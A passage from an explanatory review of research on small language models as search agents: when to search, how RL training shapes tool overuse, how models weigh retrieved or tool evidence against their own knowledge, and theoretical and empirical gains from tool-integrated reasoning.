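| gpt-oss-20B, high effort | 21.1% | 34.6% | 23.9 | – |
| gpt-oss-20B, low effort | 4.1% | 13.4% | 1.9 | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 0.9 | 83.3% |

Qwen3-32B, an open model, was 25 points behind GPT-4.1 when it had to search for documents, but only 10 points behind when it was given them. Six of those 10 points came from questions whose documents did not fit into its context. So it could read nearly as well as GPT-4.1, but it searched less than once per question on average, despite instructions to use the search tool.

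The two rows for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B come from the same weights, so the model had the same stored facts in both. With more reasoning effort, it searched about 12 times as often and its accuracy rose from 13.4% to 34.6%, close to GPT-4.1's. Much of the difference between search agents therefore seems to come from how persistently they search, which a developer can train or request. Size still helped, since the 120-billion-parameter version reached 42.9% at high effort.

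The wording of queries matters too. When Chen and colleagues used the whole question as the query, the top 100 results from a neural retriever contained 47.7% of the supporting documents. When GPT-5 wrote its own queries, it found 79% in about 22 searches with five results each.

### Small search agents against large ones

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Search, Do not Guess* that small models search less than larger ones, even though they know less. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B to imitate successful searches by the 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, but this helped only a little. The larger model often skipped searches for facts it already knew, and the small model learned to skip them too, without knowing the facts.

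They then kept only the runs in which the larger model searched for everything, and discarded any containing phrases such as "I remember". Scores here measure word overlap between an answer and the correct one.

| Test | 1.7B, ordinary imitation | 1.7B, trained to always search | 8B, no extra training | 32B, no extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 47.9 | 57.6 | 58.2 | 60.3 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 44.1 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 69.9 |
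| Bamboogle | 53.2 | 70.6 | 71.5 | 73.1 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 10.1 | 10.0 | 16.0 | 21.0 |

HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and Bamboogle questions require a few linked facts, and on these the 1.7B model matched one almost five times its size. On BrowseComp-Plus, always searching made no difference, probably because its questions describe people and things without naming them. A model has to work out what to search for, and always searching does not help it do that.

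The small model also had some trouble with reading. Liu and colleagues took questions that the 32B model had answered correctly and gave the 1.7B model the evidence from those successful searches. It answered 74.7% correctly, so it got about a quarter wrong despite having sufficient evidence. They compare this with the 47.9% it scored when it searched for itself, but that is also its HotpotQA score in the table, so the two figures may come from different questions.

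Karpathy's core would also have to know what it doesn't know, and small models are bad at this. When Liu and colleagues had each model answer from memory the 5% of queries it was most confident about, the 32B model lost 0.3 points and the small always-search model lost 4.8. *Evolve* (2026) pairs a model of 2 to 7 billion parameters with an outside knowledge store. It doesn't let the model decide when to consult the store, on the grounds that small models are unreliable judges of their own knowledge.

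Later results vary with model size and question difficulty. In *CAFE* (2026), training an older 7-billion-parameter model as a search agent raised its score on BrowseComp-Plus from 4.4% to only 7.7%. *How Harnesses Reshape Agentic Search* (2026) reports a much better result for a 27-billion-parameter model trained to work with software that tracks the state of the search. Its average recall (the share of needed material found) was 79.8% over five tests, compared with 83.1% for the much larger GLM5.2 in the same software. The smaller model trailed by 5.2 points on Natural Questions and 7.7 on TriviaQA, both trivia-style tests, but was much closer on questions that need several steps. With different search software, GLM5.2 reached only 72%.

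Above a certain size, adding parameters may make little difference. On *LiveBrowseComp*, whose questions depend on facts from the preceding 90 days, DeepSeek v3.2 (671 billion parameters) scored 37.6%, DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6 trillion) scored 38.3%, and Kimi-K2.6 (1 trillion) scored 31.7%. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026), which tested models on open-ended database analysis, also found that size added little accuracy within one model family and that training for agentic work mattered more.

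### Giving a small model the missing knowledge

Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, tested whether small models fail because they lack information or because they reason badly. They took incorrect attempts by models with up to 14 billion parameters, stopped each attempt partway, inserted a short text $q$, and let the model continue several times. They scored each stopping point $s$ by how often the model recovered from it:

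$$V_q(s) = \frac{c}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of continuations and $c$ is how many of them end with the right answer. The effect of the text is $V_q(s) - V(s)$, where $V(s)$ is the value with nothing inserted. If one continuation in eight succeeds without the text and four in eight succeed with it, the effect is 0.375.

A hint from an unrelated problem did little, and a prompt to double-check helped modestly. Relevant information written by a stronger model helped much more, though it did not reveal the answer. Attempts that no continuation could rescue were more common in science than in mathematics, as one would expect if the models lacked facts. But larger models generally made better use of the information, just as they gain more accuracy from retrieval. So a small core would be at a disadvantage even if a tool supplied every fact it lacked.

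*Narrow and Deep* (2026), a study of an industrial plant, had a more hopeful result. Putting structured text about the plant in the prompt helped small and large models about equally, and a model with 9 billion parameters and this text beat the largest model without it. Letting the models search the plant's documents worked less well for all of them. Small models may be able to use a complete, organised description well but struggle to fit a brief hint into reasoning that has already gone wrong.

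Lee and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model to query larger models for help. The larger models received only its query, not the problem. On 1,158 problems that the original model usually failed, pass@8 rose from 21.2% to 46.0%, above the 41.6% of a 14-billion-parameter model working alone. An 8-billion-parameter model trained to query larger models reached 51.8%. The 4-billion-parameter model reached only 25.8% when trained to retrieve documents instead. These small models work as cognitive cores of a sort, but the larger models can reason as well as recall, so some of the gain may come from their reasoning.

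### What models learn to reason from

Goedecke's objection depends on what a model's reasoning was built from. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, investigated this in two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they took 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematics questions and estimated how much each of 5 million pretraining documents had influenced the answers. Retraining the model without each document would be far too expensive, so they used an approximation:

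$$\mathcal{I}(x) = -\nabla_\theta f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the loss on document $x$, $f$ is the log-probability of the answer, $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient with respect to the weights, and $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss. A document scores highly if its effect on the weights makes the answer more probable.

The 500 most influential documents contained the answers to 55% of factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger, compared with 7.4% and none of the mathematics questions. The influential documents for mathematics mostly showed a method, such as code for calculating the slope of a line. The same documents tended to influence slope questions with different numbers, while different factual questions mostly had different influential documents. Text from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites,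 was ten times as common among the most influential documents for mathematics as in the training data overall.

These results suggest that a developer could remove many individual facts without harming this kind of reasoning. They do not refute Goedecke, because the influential documents were often concrete worked examples. The model may have kept only the general method, or it may still depend on traces of the examples. The study also sampled a small part of the training text, left out fine-tuning and covered only simple mathematics. Its findings are somewhat at odds with the experiment by Merullo and colleagues, in which deleting components used for memorised material damaged arithmetic.

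Later work shows that models can learn some useful structure from text that contains no facts about the world. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) trained models on sequences generated by simple algorithms and found that certain kinds of sequence improved specific algorithmic skills. These skills are much narrower than those a search agent needs.

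### Putting tool formats in another model

A model also has to know the exact format of each tool call, though a separate model can store this knowledge. *Factored Agents* (Roth, Hidey et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to plan and a small model to turn its plain-language instructions into formatted calls. This reverses the cognitive core, since the large model reasons and the small one memorises. On simulated customer service tasks for a shop, adding a 4-billion-parameter model raised success from 37% to 45%. On airline tasks, the same model lowered success from 29% to 25%, while a 12-billion-parameter model raised it to 31%. The baseline was GPT-4o writing calls from a prompt, without its built-in tool support, so the gains might be smaller against a stronger baseline.

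Memorising tool formats also lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, but not on a set of other reasoning tasks. This somewhat supports keeping the formats apart from the planner. Skill with tools involves more than formats, though. Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *Pushing the Limits of LLM Tool Calling* that knowledge from specific cases helped models use tools reliably, while abstract knowledge about intentions helped little.

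### What can leave the weights

The safest facts to remove from a model's parameters are isolated ones that Li calls incompressible, such as the founding year of an obscure museum. A model rarely needs such a fact to reason about anything else, and the model can look it up. The evidence for this is fairly strong for questions that name their subject. Exact tool formats also look removable, but the evidence for that is limited and mixed.

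A model must still store methods of reasoning in its parameters, along with enough background knowledge to recognise what a question describes and know where to look. The evidence for how much background knowledge it needs is indirect. Small models know less than large ones but also reason less well, so comparing them cannot show which weakness causes a failed search. None of the studies covered here ran the better experiment, which would remove background knowledge from a capable model, leave its reasoning intact, and see which searches fail.

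Background knowledge may take up only a small share of a model's parameters. Suppose a core needs a million background facts and each takes 100 bits, several times what a birthday takes. At 2 bits per parameter, the best rate that Allen-Zhu and Li measured reliably, the facts would fit into 50 million parameters, or 5% of Karpathy's billion. The training text would have to repeat each fact often enough, but a developer who wants a small core has little to gain from removing common knowledge along with the obscure facts.

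## Deciding when to search and how far to trust the result

Even a model with all the background knowledge it needs can look up things it already knows, guess at things it doesn't, or abandon a correct answer because of a bad search result. A better datastore does not solve these problems. Training has to put into the weights the ability to judge when to search and how far to believe what comes back.

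### When a search is worth its cost

A model should search when the expected gain in accuracy is worth more than the search costs. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, give a rule that simplifies to

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{search}) - P(\text{right} \mid \text{memory}) > \frac{c}{R}$$

where $R$ is the value of a right answer and $c$ is the extra cost of searching, in the same units. If a right answer is worth 1 and a search costs 0.05, the search has to raise the chance of a right answer by more than 5 percentage points. The probabilities in this table are invented.

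| Question | Right from memory | Right after a search | Value of a right answer | Gain needed | Search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding year of an obscure museum | 10% | 76% | 1 | 5 points | Yes |
| Capital of France | 99% | 98% | 1 | 5 points | No |
| Year a well-known film came out | 90% | 93% | 1 | 5 points | No |
| Maximum dose of a common drug | 90% | 93% | 10 | 0.5 points | Yes |

The film and the drug have the same probabilities, but a right answer about the drug is worth ten times as much, so a gain of 3 points justifies the search.

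*ToolGate* (2026), a study of agents that work with images, traces this way of thinking to Howard's 1966 work on the value of information. It is hard to apply because the model has no access to the probability of success with or without the search, and a single attempt shows only one of the two outcomes. *SearchHorizonBench* (2026) therefore compares two continuations from the same point, one that keeps searching and one that answers at once. Predictors based on past runs explained less than 2% of the variation in the value of the extra searching. Information about the gain on each question mattered more than information about the cost (2.48 points against 0.68).

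The gain from search also depends on the subject. In *TimeSeek* (2026), a test of AI forecasters, search helped with economics and sports but was often neutral or harmful in politics, science and technology.

### Selective retrieval by popularity

An early method left the decision to a simple rule outside the model. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, the researchers compared GPT-3's answers with and without a retrieved Wikipedia paragraph:

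| | Right with retrieval | Wrong with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Right without retrieval | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong without retrieval | 17% | 49% |

Retrieval raised accuracy from 34% to 41%, but always choosing the better of the model's answers with and without retrieval would have raised it to 51%. Bad search results explain most of the cases where retrieval turned a right answer into a wrong one. The retrieved paragraph contained the answer for 88% of the questions the model got right only with retrieval, but for only 14% of those it got right only without retrieval.

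Adaptive Retrieval checks how many views the subject's Wikipedia page gets and retrieves only if the number is below a threshold, which is set separately for each type of question, such as who directed a film. The best version reached 46.5%, 5.3 points above the best policy that treated all questions alike. In this version, GPT-3 wrote its own background passage when it did not retrieve one, so 51% is not its upper limit. The method also roughly halved the cost of using GPT-3. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters benefited much less, because they stored so few facts that they needed retrieval for almost every question.

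Page views only work for questions about a single named subject, and they measure fame rather than what a particular model has stored. As Li's founding-year questions showed, a model may have stored a lot about a famous institution but not the year it opened. Later researchers have therefore tried to train the model to decide when to search.

### Why Search-R1 searches for everything

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained search agents by reinforcement learning (RL), which makes higher-reward outputs more likely. The prompt tells the model to reason first and says it can search if it finds it lacks some knowledge. The reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

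The models learned to search well from this simple reward. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1% over seven sets of questions, compared with 30.4% for a fixed search step and 27.6% for similar training without search. As in LMLM training, the researchers left retrieved text out of the loss. When they included it, the average was 34.3%.

The model also searched more as training went on. The reward has no penalty for searching, so $c$ in the rule is zero, and a search is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a right answer by even a hundredth of a percentage point. Zeng and colleagues call this rational overuse, since the model is doing what its reward encourages.

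*AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) later retested the published 7-billion-parameter model and found that it searched on every question, including the 27.6% it could have answered without searching.

### Teaching a model to skip a search

Lin and colleagues tested an obvious remedy, penalizing each search. The reward was 1 minus 0.05 per search for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The models searched less, but they also skipped searches they needed.

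One possible reason is that GRPO, the RL algorithm in their paper, compares several attempts at the same question. It scores attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation. Suppose there are two attempts. If one is right and the other wrong, their rewards are 1 and 0, and their scores are +1 and −1. If both are right but one used a search, their rewards are 1 and 0.95, and their scores are again +1 and −1. On a question the model can already answer, training therefore pushes as hard against one search as it would against a wrong answer elsewhere, and the habit of not searching may spread to questions that need it.

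AdaSearch separates answering from the decision to search. In the first stage, the model practises each question under two prompts, one that allows only its own knowledge and one that allows search, and earns a reward for right answers under both. The researchers then have the model answer each training question several times from memory, and they label the question as one it can answer unaided if at least half the answers are right. In the second stage, the model learns to predict this label after reasoning about what it knows. When a user asks a question, the model first decides whether to search and then answers under the matching prompt.

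Lin and colleagues measure these decisions with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of skipped searches that the model did not need. Recall is how often the model skipped the search when it could answer the question unaided. The table shows results for two models with 3 billion parameters.

| Training | Qwen2.5 accuracy | Qwen2.5 decision score | Llama 3.2 accuracy | Llama 3.2 decision score |
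|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 38.1% | 0.1 | 40.7% | 2.1 |
| Charge of 0.05 per search | 33.2% | 47.3 | 36.2% | 53.4 |
| AdaSearch | 36.0% | 54.0 | 39.0% | 60.6 |

AdaSearch made 34–38% fewer searches than Search-R1 and lost about 2 points of accuracy. Search-R1 made about one search per question or more, so AdaSearch avoided at least about 34 searches per 100 questions and lost at most about six correct answers for every 100 searches avoided. If 100 searches cost a developer less than six correct answers are worth, the developer would do better to let a small model search every time. This fits Liu and colleagues' success with always searching.

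The decision score makes the improvement look larger than it is, because a model that always searches gets zero. Under the formula, a model that never searched and answered 23.1% of questions correctly from memory would score about 38, although the paper's table gives 23.1 for this case. The decisions are also still poor. When the Qwen model trained with AdaSearch decided to skip a search, it could answer correctly without searching only 45% of the time, compared with 53% for the Llama model.

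### Tool calls compared with unaided ability

Zeng and colleagues measured much more precisely what models can do alone, using mathematics problems and a Python tool instead of search. They had each model attempt every problem 1,024 times without the tool and recorded the share of right answers. They then gave it the tool for eight more attempts and counted its calls. A model that judges its own ability well should call the tool less often on problems it nearly always solves without it.

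The researchers found no such pattern. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it solved unaided more than 90% of the time, more than on problems it found harder. Both Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 often made no call on problems they solved less than 20% of the time. The models therefore both overused and underused the tool. The experiment covered only mathematics, where success depends on skill as well as stored knowledge, and Zeng and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to search.

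Training with a reward for the final answer alone made the overuse worse. During such training, the calls made by a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem. The researchers tried two remedies:

- They showed models pairs of successful attempts at the same problem and trained them to prefer the one with fewer calls. Calls fell by 23% in Qwen3-8B and by 83% in ReTool-32B, a model already trained to use Python, and average accuracy did not fall.
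- They subtracted 0.05 from the reward for each call in a correct attempt. Calls fell by 67% in a 7-billion-parameter model and by 61% in a 32-billion-parameter one, and average accuracy changed by about a point. The smaller model did lose 4 points on one set of competition problems.

The same penalty of 0.05 had lowered the accuracy of Lin and colleagues' models by 4 to 5 points. The results may differ because a model can still work through a calculation without Python, but it cannot work out a museum's opening date without search.

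Models sometimes use a tool even when they have answered that the task needs none. *From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on tasks that include 398 needing no tool, such as translation and summarising. Each model first answered which tools a task required, and separately did the task with tools available. GPT-5 answered that no tool was needed on 94% of the no-tool tasks, but did only 59% of them without one. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 68% and 33%. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, with 24% and 46%.

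The unneeded calls did not obviously lead to wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking and Qwen3-Max both passed 96% of these tasks, the highest rates in the test, although they called tools on 86% and 81% of them. GPT-5 called tools on far fewer and passed 61%. On tasks like these, overuse may mainly waste time and money. A search can also bring harmful text into the context.

### When a page contradicts what the model knows

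In May 2024, a search engine's AI answers included advice to put glue in pizza sauce and to eat a rock a day. The advice came from a joke on a forum and a satirical article. According to *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), the language model behind the answers had enough knowledge in its parameters to reject the advice, but it repeated what the pages said.

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured how often this happens. They wrote 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places, and found a document that answered each one. They then changed the answer in the document by varying amounts and compared each model's response with the one it gave without the document. The models are old now, but the experiment tests for both kinds of mistake, following a wrong document and ignoring a right one.

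| Model | Followed a wrong document when its own answer was right | Followed a right document when its own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 79.3% |

Claude Opus followed wrong documents about half as often as GPT-4o but followed correct ones just as often, so a model can resist errors without becoming less likely to accept correct information.

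Models were more likely to adopt a document's answer when they were less confident in their own answer and when the two answers were closer. For example, GPT-4o's own answer for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation was 20 mg, while the reference answer was 30 mg. It accepted 30 mg from the original document and 45 mg from an altered one, but kept its own answer when the document gave 300 mg. This tendency protects a model from absurd errors, but a dose that is 50% too high can also be dangerous.

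How often a model accepts a false document depends heavily on how researchers create the document. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two earlier results that seem to disagree. Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced the answer in a passage with a wrong one, and models ignored the passage about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages written to support the wrong answer, and models changed their answers about 96% of the time. When only the answer is replaced, the rest of the passage still fits the original answer and so provides evidence against the new one, while a passage written around the wrong answer has no such inconsistency. A page written to mislead would be more like the passages Xie and colleagues used, so tests that only swap a name or number probably overstate how well models resist false information.

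Retrieved pages can also contradict each other. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites a finding by Liu and colleagues (2025) that 25% of open-domain questions lead to contradictory evidence, even when the question is unambiguous.

### A threshold for changing an answer

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*, worked out when a tool's result should change a model's belief. (They are not the group that developed LMLMs.) They use log-odds, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, instead of probabilities. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 80% has 1.39 and 90% has 2.20.

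Let $\eta$ be the log-odds that the model gives the correct answer before using the tool, and $\nu$ the log-odds that the tool's result supports. If the model gives the tool a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, its revised log-odds are

$$\rho = (1-\lambda)\,\eta + \lambda\,\nu$$

The revised belief always lies between the model's initial belief and the one the tool supports. Suppose the model starts with 90% belief in the correct answer and the tool supports 80%. The model stays at 90% if it gives the tool a weight of 0, falls to about 86% with a weight of one half, and falls to 80% with a weight of 1. Any positive weight on the tool therefore lowers the model's belief in the correct answer.

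A tool's results vary, so the researchers replace $\nu$ with a random quantity $M$ and look for the weight that minimises the expected loss:

$$L(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + e^{-((1-\lambda)\eta + \lambda M)}\right)\right]$$

This is the average of the usual loss, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. The function is convex, which means that its slope never decreases as $\lambda$ grows. If the loss is already rising at $\lambda = 0$, it keeps rising, and zero is the best weight. The slope at zero is

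$$L'(0) = -(1-p)\left(\mathbb{E}[M] - \eta\right)$$

where $p$ is the model's initial probability for the correct answer. For a model at 90% and a tool with expected log-odds of 1.39, the slope is $-0.1 \times (1.39 - 2.20) \approx +0.08$. The loss rises, so the model should ignore the tool. If the model starts at 60%, with log-odds of 0.41, the slope is about −0.39, and giving the tool some weight reduces the loss. The threshold is therefore where the model's own log-odds equal the tool's expected log-odds.

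The formula is an assumption about how models revise their beliefs, and it is not the right way to combine independent evidence. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the model is 90% sure of one, and a tool that makes its own independent errors is right 80% of the time. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds. If the tool agrees, the odds become $9 \times 4 = 36$ to 1, or 97%. If it disagrees, they become 9 to 4, or 69%. The tool is useful even though it is less reliable than the model's belief, and a weighted average cannot capture the extra confidence from agreement. Under either approach, the model should keep its answer here.

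Another difficulty is that $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, so computing it requires knowing which answer is correct. A model that is 90% sure of a wrong answer assigns at most 10% to the right one, so by the theorem it should rely on the tool. But its confidence would be the same 90% if its answer were right, so it can apply the threshold only if its confidence is a good guide to whether it is right.

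### How often tools spoil correct answers

Zhao and colleagues tested the theorem by giving three open models multiple-choice questions, mostly on science and mathematics, with access to Python and a Wikipedia search. They recorded the probability of the correct answer before and after tool use. They could not observe the tool's expected support directly, so they estimated it from the average result in similar cases.

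| Model | Right answer became wrong when the model's belief was stronger than the tool's estimated support | Right answer became wrong in other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 15.2% | 0.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 33.0% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24.5% | 0.1% |

Some of this contrast results from how the comparison is set up. The second column includes cases in which the model was already wrong before using the tool, so the tool could not turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The tool's support is also estimated from the outcomes of similar cases, so the first column is partly selected for the kinds of question on which tools made answers worse.

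The contrast could also arise because strong beliefs have more room to fall. The researchers checked this for Qwen3-Coder-30B by shuffling the observed changes in belief among the cases. In the actual data, the probability of the correct answer fell from above 50% to below it in 15.3% of the risky cases. A simple shuffle gave 6.1%, and a stricter one, which only swapped changes between questions of similar difficulty from the same test, gave 10.2%. The stricter shuffle leaves about a third of the falls unexplained, which still supports the theorem, but much less strongly than the contrast between 15.2% and 0.5%.

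A correct tool result can still lead to a wrong answer. On a multiple-choice question about the number of ways to choose 82 things from 85, Qwen3-Coder-30B first gave a probability of 99% to the correct option, which was that both 98,770 and an equivalent formula were right. After Python confirmed that the two were equal, the model switched to an option with only the number, on the grounds that it was more direct, and gave that option a probability of 99%.

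The researchers also had experts examine 240 wrong answers given after tool use. In 35% of them, the model used a tool result to support an answer that the result contradicted. In 25%, the result was irrelevant, and in 15% it was correct but the model misread what it meant for the options. The experts agreed only moderately on these labels. In a larger automatic check, the model gave its wrong answer a probability of at least 80% in 98% of the cases where the evidence was contradictory or irrelevant, so a user who saw only the final confidence would have had little warning.

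### The same clue with different introductions

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the way a clue is introduced changes how much weight a model gives it. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and confidently before misleading information from a tool led it to a wrong answer. People rewrote that information as a short clue. The models received the same clue with four different introductions and could not run any tools.

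| Introduction | Average share of answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| An external tool reports the clue | 49.8% |
| The clue is additional reference information | 44.1% |
| The model's earlier reasoning may have overlooked the clue | 69.2% |
| An external tool reports the clue, with a warning that tools can be wrong | 19.1% |

Since the evidence was the same each time, the differences must come from the wording. Suggesting that the model had overlooked something did more damage than mentioning a tool. So besides trusting tools too much, models seem to treat an invitation to reconsider as a sign that they were wrong.

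The warning cut the errors by more than half, but its effect varied widely between models. With it, Qwen3.5-9B never changed its answer, while Qwen3-Coder-30B still changed 37% of its answers. The researchers had chosen questions on which models had already gone wrong, so these rates are much higher than one would expect in ordinary use. Because every clue was false, a model that distrusted all tool results would do well on this test but would lose the benefit of correct ones.

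Always pushing the answer towards the retrieved text is risky too. AdaCAD, a method described in *Don't Pick a Winner*, compares a model's predictions with and without the text and pushes the answer further towards the text when the two differ more. A large difference shows that the model and the text conflict, but not which is wrong. On questions the model could answer correctly alone, AdaCAD gave a wrong answer for 70% of the wrong texts, compared with 20% when the same model simply read the text. The paper proposes starting from an estimate of each source's reliability, and showing the user both the model's answer and the text's before committing to one.

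Another remedy is to answer twice, once with tools and once without. Zhao and colleagues' method, CASE, then chooses the attempt in which the model's probability for the final answer is concentrated on fewer options. With one attempt of each kind, it raised accuracy by 2 to 4 points over choosing at random whenever the two disagreed. When only the unaided answer was right, CASE chose it 60–81% of the time, and when only the answer with tools was right, CASE chose that one 51–71% of the time. The method cannot help when both answers are wrong, as they were in over 40% of disagreements.

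### Does it matter if the average still rises?

Tool use still helped on average in Zhao and colleagues' main experiment. It raised the probability of the correct answer by 17.2 points, and only 16% of cases fell in the risky group. This is a good argument for tools if a developer has to choose between using them on every question and never using them. But a model can decide question by question, and the average doesn't show how much it could gain by deciding better.

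Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) show in *ReVision* how large that gain could be. They gave Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model, 11,572 questions about images, both with and without tools (search, web pages and Python). Tools raised accuracy from 57.8% to 60.1%. But the model got 9.7% of all the questions right without tools and wrong with them, about one in six of those it could answer alone. Since overall accuracy still rose, it must have got about 12% right only with tools. A system that always chose the better of the two answers would have scored about 70%.

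Some of these reversals would have happened without tools, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Pan and colleagues do not report how often a model without tools gets a question right once and wrong the next time, so the 9.7% is an upper estimate of the harm from tools.

They did find a change in behaviour that might explain some of it. With tools available, the model wrote 60–90% less reasoning in each turn. On five of the six tests, it also wrote less reasoning in total. It may have spent less effort on the image because it expected the search results to settle the question. (Whether tools also make a model's reasoning or proofs worse is a separate question.)

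Their remedy is an optional action that makes the model look at the image again. The same model, with its tools switched off, reviews the image and the evidence so far and returns an analysis. This raised accuracy to 64.7% and used only 5% more reasoning tokens than ordinary tool use. Some of the improvement came from asking the model to write down what it knew and what was still uncertain. On one test, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 71.0% when the action returned only a placeholder, and to 73.1% when it returned a real analysis, but on two other tests the placeholder helped little or not at all.

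Whether tools raise average accuracy also depends on the questions people ask. Zeng and colleagues sorted school mathematics problems by whether a model usually solved them without tools. Across six leading models, access to Python lowered average accuracy on the easier problems from 93.2% to 86.4% and raised it on the harder ones from 16.4% to 46.0%. At those rates, tools would lower overall accuracy if more than about 81% of the problems were easy for the model. That threshold is uncertain because sorting problems by only eight unaided attempts exaggerates both the loss and the gain. Still, a tool that improves results on a difficult benchmark could make an assistant less accurate for users who mostly ask easy questions.

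## Whether tools replace reasoning or add to it

Access to Python nearly tripled average accuracy on the harder mathematics problems in Zeng and colleagues' tests. The higher score does not show how the models reached their answers. A model might devise a plan that only a computer can carry out, or it might skip the mathematical argument and have a program try values until one fits. Researchers have found models doing both, and which is more common depends on the kind of task.

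### What a tool adds in theory

RL can only reinforce solutions that a model sometimes writes. Fang Wu and colleagues (2025) proved that if a model has no chance of writing a certain solution before training, it has none afterwards either. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) proves two theorems about how a tool such as a Python interpreter lifts this limit.

One theorem concerns a model's empirical support, the set of outputs that it writes with at least some small probability $\varepsilon$. For some threshold and some problems,

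$$\text{supp}_\varepsilon(q_{\text{text}}) \subsetneq \text{supp}_\varepsilon(p_{\text{tool}})$$

where $q_{\text{text}}$ describes the model working in text alone and $p_{\text{tool}}$ the same model with a tool. A model with a tool can ignore it, so it can still write everything it could write before. To show that it can also write something new, Lin and Xu use a random oracle, an imaginary black box that assigns each input a random string of $m$ bits and always returns the same string for the same input. Suppose a problem asks for the oracle's output. A model with access to the oracle can query it and copy the result, while a model without access has to guess all $m$ bits. For a correct solution $y^*$, this gives

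$$q_{\text{text}}(y^*) = p_{\text{tool}}(y^*) \cdot 2^{-m}$$

With $m = 20$, if the model writes a solution half the time with the oracle, it writes that solution about once in two million attempts without it.

The oracle expands what the model can output without improving its insight. The oracle's output follows no pattern, so the model can't work it out by reasoning, but can copy it with almost no thought. The proof would also hold if the tool were a telephone directory. It establishes what a model could do with a tool, rather than what a trained model does. A model that has learned to use Python for everything may rarely write the text solutions it used before, and the probability of some of them could fall below the threshold.

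The other theorem is about calculations that a model could in principle write out in text. Lin and Xu call an algorithm feasible for a model if at least one way of writing it out fits within a budget of $B$ tokens. They prove that, for large enough problems, a model with a tool has feasible algorithms that the same model without one lacks. For example, a Python loop that checks every number up to ten million takes a few dozen tokens, but writing out each check in prose would take 100 million tokens at ten tokens per check. Lin and Xu's models could write at most 16,384 tokens, enough to check about 1,600 numbers.

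However, the theorem compares algorithms, and more than one algorithm may solve the same problem. A model without Python cannot add the numbers from one to ten million one at a time, but it can multiply 10,000,000 by 10,000,001 and halve the result. The theorem does not establish how many problems have such a shortcut or how often a model would find it.

### Results over 256 attempts

Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B with RL on 10,000 mathematics problems with Python available, then compared it with Qwen3-8B working in text alone. They gave each model up to 256 attempts per problem. If a tool only made a model more reliable on problems it could already solve, the gap in pass@k should close as $k$ grows.

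| Test | Text, 1 attempt | Python, 1 attempt | Text, 256 attempts | Python, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 78.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8% | 68.4% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 35.9% | 51.3% | 68.4% | 82.0% |

Each AIME competition has only 30 problems, so the gaps at 256 attempts amount to two and three problems. Omni-MATH-512, a set of 512 very hard problems, gives firmer evidence. For 15.4% of them, the model with Python found a solution and the text model never did. The reverse was true for 1.8%.

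The text model in this comparison seems to be the original Qwen3-8B without the extra training, so training may explain part of the gap. Bai, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, separated the effect of training from that of code by testing a 7-billion-parameter model before and after RL, both with and without code. When many attempts were allowed, the model with code but without RL scored highest. The interpreter therefore extended what the model could solve, and RL did not extend it further.

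In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai and Shao (2026) reach a different conclusion about training. They studied agents that interact with their environment over several rounds, and found that the RL-trained agent's lead over the untrained one grew with the number of attempts. Training an agent to imitate solutions to the same tasks instead narrowed the range of problems it could solve. Differences between the tasks may explain the disagreement with Bai and colleagues, whose model averaged only one or two programs per answer. An agent that has to combine many steps may have more to learn from trial and error.

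Python also helped on problems that need little computation. Lin and Xu had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how readily each Omni-MATH problem can be solved with standard algorithms. On the problems with the lowest ratings, the model with Python still outperformed the model without it by about 9 percentage points at 256 attempts. Some of its solutions used code to explore examples before committing to an argument, and others turned an abstract problem into one that a program could solve.

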